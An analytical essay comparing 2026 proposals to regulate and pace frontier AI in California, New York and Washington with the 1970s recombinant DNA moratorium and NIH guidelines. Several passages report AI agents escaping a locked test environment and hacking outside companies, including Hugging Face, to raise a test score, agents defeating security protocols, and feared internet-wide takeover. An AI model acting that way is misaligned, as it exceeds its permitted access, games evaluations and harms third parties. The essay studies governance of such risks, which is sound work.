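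SB 53 gives the state no say in what the precautions should be. It dropped SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, compulsory audits and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal without the liability for catastrophes. Anthropic had warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 is somewhat stronger than that because the Attorney General can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, although this also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

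SB 53's penalties are small. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly staff analysis, and $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The final version of SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been over $10 million.

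No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check what companies have reported.

### CalCompute without a budget

Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that SB 53 would create "a public cloud compute cluster", but the law only provides for a consortium to design one and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The consortium itself depends on an appropriation.

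The state left CalCompute out of its 2026 budget during a review in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed the consortium itself, with the agency's approval. Its members include researchers from seven California universities, and they plan to deliver a report by the January deadline. Without an appropriation, the agency probably has no legal duty to meet that deadline, so the work depends on the group's willingness to do it.

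On paper, this is partial survival, because the regulator was dropped and the research plan became law. That description doesn't fit what happened in practice, since by 2026 the largest developers had binding duties to publish and report while the research plan had no budget. There is also no sign that anyone traded the regulator for CalCompute. Both were in the first draft, and neither Anthropic's letters nor OpenAI's objected to the cluster. It lasted because nobody had a reason to fight it, though those who controlled the budget didn't want it enough to fund it.

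New York made nearly the opposite choice with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the other duties close to SB 53's. But the changes also added an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether a standing staff can make up for weaker duties.

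### Oversight returns to the agenda

In 2026 the California legislature removed another proposed regulator from a bill. The version of SB 813 that passed the state Senate would have established an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The version that the legislature passed in August instead told the Government Operations Agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can test AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Using an existing agency is usually cheaper than founding one, so the industry may not have caused the change.

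Newsom signed that bill in September and then ordered officials to recommend stronger rules. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. These incidents prompted a push for stronger rules, as a regulatory trigger is supposed to, though no law had named them in advance.

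The recommendations, published in November, would require independent testing. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If he does, prescriptive rules will arrive at about the time Anthropic guessed in 2024 that they might make sense.

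The same recommendations would also fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verifiers, and independent researchers would use it to test advanced models as part of oversight, StateScoop reported. Developers would then be paying for research they did not control. The surcharge would raise little, however, unless the legislature also requires them to use the verifiers.

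## The 2026 calls to pace AI development: tools, voluntary promises or binding limits

By the summer of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for an outside body that could keep their own models off the market. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees made a milder request, for US government support in developing tools to control the pace of automated AI research. By early December Congress had passed no law to create such a body or support such tools, although six companies had made voluntary safety promises to President Trump.

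Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the growing support for a slowdown to three disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. On 4 June it said that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

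### OpenAI's April paper

OpenAI made the first of the year's requests on 6 April, in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that the paper's ideas ranged from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks, and that OpenAI offered them as a starting point for discussion. They therefore bound nobody and gave officials nothing to decide. Anton Leicht, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", because changes on that scale need years of political effort and OpenAI had not said who would do that work.

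Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had clashed with OpenAI over California's SB 53, thought the paper's suggestions on auditing, incident reporting and government restrictions on some uses of AI were good. But he pointed out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for rules the industry likes. The committee had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which contains some of the measures the paper endorsed.

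Brockman's donations, though the choices of only one executive, support Leicht's charge better than the paper's vagueness does, since a discussion paper is supposed to be vague. Soribel Feliz, who worked in the Senate during the nine AI forums of 2023, complained instead that the ideas still lacked a mechanism to carry them out. She had heard all of them at the forums and had them in her handwritten notes.

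### Three designs for a regulator

OpenAI became more specific in June, when it proposed that outside evaluators assess frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), these evaluators would not be able to block a model's deployment, and policymakers would have to build much of what the evaluation system needed to work.

Eight days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a regulator that could block the release of an AI model, based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to let a qualified third party test those models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government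 could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman published their own proposals within about five weeks of Amodei's. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared the three. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body overseen by the federal government, similar to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Altman wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

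| Question | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers of models above a computing threshold | At first, companies that volunteer | Countries and companies that want certification |
| Who decides? | The federal government, using third-party tests | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
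| Can they stop anyone? | Yes, from the first day | Not at first; its reviews could later become a condition of selling a model | By withholding access to frontier models and markets |
| What is the trigger? | An unacceptable level of one of four risks | A planned release, if the company submits it for review | Failure to meet the forum's standards |

The fifth question, about money, matters most for Hassabis's plan. A body that depends on industry fees has a reason to please the companies that pay it most, although federal oversight could offset this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework with the same title as the essay, proposes that governments and industry jointly ensure that independent evaluators have enough funding.

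In 2024 Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules in California but guessed that they might make sense in two or three years. Amodei's essay also explained that choice, partly by the Collingridge dilemma. He said nobody had known what form the risks would take, so he had backed disclosure laws first and expected the evidence they produced to guide stricter ones. In June 2026, a little under two years after Anthropic's guess, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation.

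That is good evidence that Anthropic's earlier doubts were sincere, but weaker evidence that postponing was wise. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had argued that starting with disclosure and adding binding rules later was too slow for somebody who expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light disclosure law, so there was little reason to expect stricter rules in less than a year.

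### What the employees asked for

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text of *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July. Its signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Their only request was that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

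This counts as a request for research under the five questions. It would bind nobody, and it names no decision-maker, budget or power to stop a company. It also contains no trigger, because the signatories set no date for finishing the tools and described no event that would oblige anyone to use them. The chemical company DuPont went further in the 1970s, when it promised to stop making certain chemicals if research showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer.

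The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, but they were a small part of the industry. Zvi quotes a count of 1,095 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or about 4 per cent of those companies' staff as estimated from LinkedIn. Half of the 1,095 worked at Anthropic, where almost one in ten employees signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Nobody has published an earlier draft, so we can't tell whether OpenAI weakened the request or only edited it. Zvi thinks the mild wording was deliberate and right. People could sign if they agreed that the world should prepare to slow down, even if they disagreed about whether it should do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told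 Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

### Why the tools might have to come first

The signatories did not define the tools, but an example makes the need for them clearer. Suppose two rival companies agree that for 60 days after training a much stronger model, neither will use it to help build the next one. To keep that bargain they need at least three things:

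1. **A common measure of capability.** Without one, each company can decide that its new model is not much stronger and that the agreement does not apply.
2. **A view inside the company.** The forbidden work happens in private data centres and looks like ordinary programming. Somebody has to check which models ran, on how many computers, and for what purpose.
3. **A body that both companies trust to act on a breach.** Otherwise the one that keeps its word loses 60 days to the one that cheats.

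If any of these is missing, each company has a reason to break the agreement before the other does. That is why the signatories wrote of competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The problem is worse between countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust each other.

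Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, gave the best argument for building such tools early. She wrote that a way to slow development "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis" and could do more harm than good if designed badly (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatories' statements). She added that building the capacity was separate from deciding whether to use it, and that the decision required great caution and broad international consensus.

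Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took the request most literally. In a guest post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the belief that companies were moving rapidly towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure what would follow. Their recommendations include using the US government's talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

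### Whether the letter postponed a decision

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, so readers could assume the first when the signatories meant the second. He also doubted that better security and oversight would restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, a government could finish the tools the signatories asked for and still be unable to restrain such an AI.

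Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote in her comment that "we need binding regulatory oversight" of frontier AI immediately, because the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the letter but wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

The argument for developing tools first is strong for an international limit on the speed of research but much weaker for rules inside one country. Without any agreement with China, Congress could require American companies to report incidents, admit inspectors and submit models for testing, and the inspectors would help to develop the missing measurements. Some of the tools also turned out to depend more on companies' permission than on new inventions. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have,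 and by October six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had that access.

For Anthropic, the letter did not replace a demand for oversight, because Amodei asked for a blocking power in June and again in November. By contrast, OpenAI's Altman requested licensing in 2023 but opposed prior approval in 2025, and his company's June plan gave evaluators no veto. A request for tools suited that position well, though it would be unfair to conclude that the roughly 350 signatories from OpenAI signed to advance it.

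The July hacking incident showed how a trigger for pausing development can fail when the company itself decides whether it has been met. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have crossed the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI would not confirm whether it had. Altman did say that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, so the company may have done roughly what it had promised, but outsiders could not check.

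### From tools to speed limits

In September the calls became more specific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

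Amodei said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He wanted a slowdown now because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet.

On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described what he wanted in its place:

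- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, with disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a government power to block releases, internal use and training;
- embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- a "speed limit", such as a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors;
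- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training was new. In June, Amodei had asked only for control over deployment. That would not have covered the research prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It waited 14 days before using each new model to work on future ones, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. He argued for a law because a company that waits longer than its rivals falls behind. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company could put the public at risk.

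The threshold for blocking a model would determine how readily the government could use that power. In October Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft for Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the draft's threshold was more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A number is easier to argue about in court than "unacceptable risk", but officials would have to estimate the harm before it happened. The Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, so an official who wanted to block the next model would have had to show that similar behaviour from a stronger system could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

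### OpenAI's proposed limit and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted the labs to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems and to have safeguards in place before each increase. They took their measure of intelligence from an essay that Pachocki had published on 22 November, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

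The measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. Developers show the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each correct next fragment of a word. The average of −ln *p* is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A better model has a lower loss, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss.

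OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. A fairly small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

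Under Pachocki's plan, no lab would cross a first limit on this scale until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Unlike the July letter, the plan includes a trigger, a measurable event that creates a duty. But each lab would take its own measurements, and Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer. Their agreement might also need government help to be lawful. Amodei had warned in September that some kinds of coordination between rival companies are legally difficult, and several signatories of the July letter cited competition law as an obstacle.

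Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to collaborate. His first main objection was that each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict, so 0.8 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.8 at another. His second was that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also push companies to do more of the later training, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

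An outside body could address the first objection by keeping a test passage secret and using it on every company's models. The second is harder to answer because it concerns what perplexity measures. Kaplan also supported placing evaluators inside the labs, where they could look at later training directly. The exchange somewhat strengthens the case for the July letter, because two companies that both wanted a limit disagreed about how to measure it. A legislator who had written perplexity into law in November would have had good reason to amend the law in December.

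### The White House prefers promises

In 2026 several company heads asked for a regulator, and the administration resisted. This was the opposite of the usual suspicion, which is that officials want a regulator and companies steer them towards research. In a June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House boasted of eliminating the previous administration's AI policies and opposing a costly mixture of state laws. Republican leaders in Congress followed Trump's lead and passed no limits on AI development.

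The administration did stop models, however. During the summer, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. This suggests a self-interested reason for the companies' requests, since a firm that officials can already block without warning may prefer an agency with published standards and a right of appeal. Amodei asked for "a well-defined administrative process" for such decisions. Self-interest does not make his request insincere, and he also had other reasons for it.

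On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

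The six companies in the accord later set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, but missing one carries no legal penalty. The companies would also choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who found a dangerous model could not stop its release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

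### Bills in Congress and the rules already in force

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill in mid-September that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three more major bills. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

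They differ in how far they go beyond that. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Altman had proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some harms to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

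The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's outline, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, well after the period in which Amodei expected agents capable of seizing the internet. Congress is very unlikely to pass it that early. Democrats will control both houses from January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer said the party would make AI a top priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto anything they passed.

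No existing federal statute fills the gap. According to a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, none mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability, and courts have become less willing to let presidents interpret emergency powers broadly. Export controls are a poor substitute because they govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, while the research that worries the signatories takes place inside American companies.

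The binding rules written for frontier models are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers California, New York and Illinois, which have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's is not yet in force. None of these laws sets the pace of development, and the companies' 2026 promises about pace all remain voluntary.

### Whether strict rules would favour the largest companies

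*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November outline. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed it as "regulatory capture". The argument is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up would have to hire them. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download also cannot recall a model if a regulator reverses its release.

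The companies reply that the rules would apply only to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most start-ups until they tried to train a frontier model. The objection still has some merit at that point, because a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete.

Unlike a licence, a limit on pace would first bind the company with the strongest model, and rivals could use the waiting period to catch up. The limit would therefore be an odd choice for a market leader that wants to protect its position, unless it also stopped rivals from catching up. Hassabis's standards body gives more reason for concern, because the largest companies would pay for the organisation that wrote the standards.

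Under Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks could at most predict capture, because Congress had not yet enacted any rules to judge. The companies have also pressed both against and for regulation. Brockman helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of New York's law and later signed a proposal for limits on superintelligence.

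## Recombinant DNA: a research funder's guidelines in place of a law

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. The scientists stopped. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter, by contrast, did not ask anyone to stop work. By 1977 Congress was considering a national commission to license laboratories in the field, but it never passed a law. Instead, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most of the research, wrote safety guidelines and enforced them through its grants.

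The biotechnology industry barely existed when the debate over recombinant DNA began. University scientists warned of the risks, wrote the first rules and did most of the lobbying against the strictest bill, and companies joined in later.

### Gene splicing and the feared epidemic

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with proteins called restriction enzymes. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so pieces of DNA from any two organisms will join if both have been cut with it. A researcher could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria would then copy the gene every time they divided. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for a toxin or antibiotic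 resistance, might escape and spread from person to person. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

The worry started with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. He intended to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step.

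### Two letters and a voluntary pause

The concern became public after the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampshire in June 1973. The biochemist Herbert Boyer described how EcoRI could join DNA from different sources, and two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, asking for a committee to study the problem and recommend action or guidelines. They also voted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

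The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, summarises the four recommendations it released in July 1974:

1. Scientists throughout the world should defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
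2. They should carefully weigh any plan to link animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses.
3. NIH should set up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

The committee's members wanted a voluntary pause, followed by rules from the agency that funded many of them. They did not ask Congress for anything. This was more than a request for research, since people gave up experiments they wanted to do, but it was less than binding oversight. The scientists had not demanded a regulator, so there was no such demand for a company or official to soften.

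The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee did not define "better" or "adequate", so the scientists would have to judge for themselves when they had met the condition. The pause still held for about seven months, and Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violation. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that their scientists knew one another.

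### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose the guests, who came from 13 countries. Judging by the list of participants, only about half a dozen worked for companies or their research institutes. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists' main task was to match precautions to hazards they could not measure. One approach was physical containment in sealed cabinets and restricted rooms. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for a second approach, using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

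Some participants already wanted to end the pause. James Watson, who had helped call for it, said he did, and Maxine Singer of NIH asked what had changed in six months. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that one panel's detailed recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation".

On the third evening, lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, the scientists then became more determined to show the world that they could finish what they had started. Many of the scientists who were sincerely worried about the hazard therefore also wanted, from the beginning, to keep outside regulators away.

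The next morning they agreed that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson, Lederberg and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the wording.

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, had sent the conference an open letter. They doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field alone and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Within a day of the final vote, a new NIH body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, had adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

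### Guidelines that followed the grant money

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, describes them as stricter than the Asilomar statement. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the most dangerous germs. A second scale measured how thoroughly scientists had weakened the host bacterium. Experiments with DNA from sources that seemed riskier required a higher level on one or both scales. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, including any that would deliberately release altered organisms into the environment.

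A researcher needed approval from a safety committee at the university and an agreement on file with NIH. NIH also had to certify each weakened strain or plasmid before anyone used it at the higher containment levels.

Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, chose to write guidelines, which have less legal force than regulations. He recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that most of the verbs were "shoulds", with a few "shalls" added after a public hearing. The first version bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply it to research they funded, but companies spending their own money could ignore it.

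Two cases show how a funder could respond when a researcher broke its rules. In the first, early in 1977, Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. He had apparently not understood the difference. He later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe. NIH took no further action, and the public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it that September.

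In the second, more serious case, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without authorisation. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. For three years he also had to attach the investigation report to certain research proposals, including any request for NIH money.

The penalties hurt Cline because he depended on NIH. But in 1977 Genentech, a new company, was already paying for another gene-splicing project at the San Francisco campus. Nobody had sent NIH an agreement covering that project, because the money came from a company contract.

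### Why Congress took up the question

In July 1976, soon after the NIH guidelines were issued, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a citizens' board studied the matter, the council let the research resume in February 1977 under standards that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than NIH's.

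A committee of federal agencies then searched existing laws for a way to cover private laboratories, including statutes on toxic chemicals, hazardous cargo and communicable disease. It concluded in March 1977 that none was adequate and that Congress should pass a new one. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found a near-consensus that a federal law was coming, with only its scope and strictness in doubt. Fredrickson counted 12 bills in that Congress.

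Many scientists also wanted a law at first. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that in the spring of 1977 researchers urged Congress to set uniform national rules because Cambridge and other towns had begun to write their own. They were asking for preemption, much as AI companies did in 2025, but they wanted a federal standard to replace the local rules.

### Kennedy's commission and Rogers's bill

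On 1 April 1977 Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, which built on the agencies' work, and then rewrote it. His version would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them from outside biology, to set safety standards and license laboratories. The Senate committee expected the commission to need about 50 inspectors and roughly $3.6 million in its first year. The commission could have revoked licences and fined violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

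The committee wanted a separate commission because the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) included NIH, which funded much of the research. This was a reasonable argument, since an official who both promotes and regulates a field may go easy on it. Kennedy also wanted to let local governments set stricter rules than the federal ones.

Representative Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, proposed a milder bill. It left authority with the HEW secretary, gave much of the daily supervision to local safety committees and reserved a substantial share of the seats for researchers. It would still have been binding on private laboratories.

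Early in 1978 Rogers and Harley Staggers, the chairman of the full House Commerce Committee, prepared a simpler bill that would have expired after two years. Burke Zimmerman, a biologist on the House staff, explained it in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. The bill would have applied the safety sections of the NIH guidelines to everyone. The HEW secretary could have inspected laboratories, suspended the department's own grants, imposed a $5,000 civil fine or asked a court to stop the work. Towns could have kept stricter rules only where necessary to protect health or the environment. A commission with no power to regulate would have studied long-term policy on genetic manipulation.

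| Question | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Kennedy's bill, 1977 | Staggers and Rogers's bill, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Researchers with NIH grants | All laboratories doing the research | All laboratories doing the research |
| Who decides? | NIH | A commission with a majority of non-biologists | The HEW secretary |
| Can they stop anyone? | Only by withholding grants or approval for funded work | Yes, by refusing or revoking a licence | Yes, through a court order |
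| What is the trigger? | A funded experiment of a listed type | Any recombinant DNA research | Any recombinant DNA research not exempted as safe |
| Who controls the research money? | NIH, for the work it funds | NIH, which would be separate from the commission | NIH, which is part of the secretary's department |

Under the 1978 bill, rules would have applied while the commission carried out its study, and Congress would have reconsidered them after a year or so. The bill is a useful answer to the argument that regulation must wait until more is known, because its drafters treated uncertainty as a reason to make the law temporary.

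### Scientists against the Senate bill

Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, led much of the opposition to Kennedy's bill. More than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles for a law, including HEW authority and strong local committees. Halvorson said the House subcommittee's bill met most of these principles. He objected that Kennedy's commission would be an expensive, unnecessary bureaucracy and that lay people would have too much authority over research proposals.

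In June 1977, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference wrote to Congress to oppose the Kennedy bill. The first public letter, which came from the same conference in 1973, had asked only for a study committee and possible guidelines, so the scientists had not simply abandoned a demand for regulation. But some of those who had asked for a national law in the spring of 1977 were trying to stop the leading Senate version by the summer.

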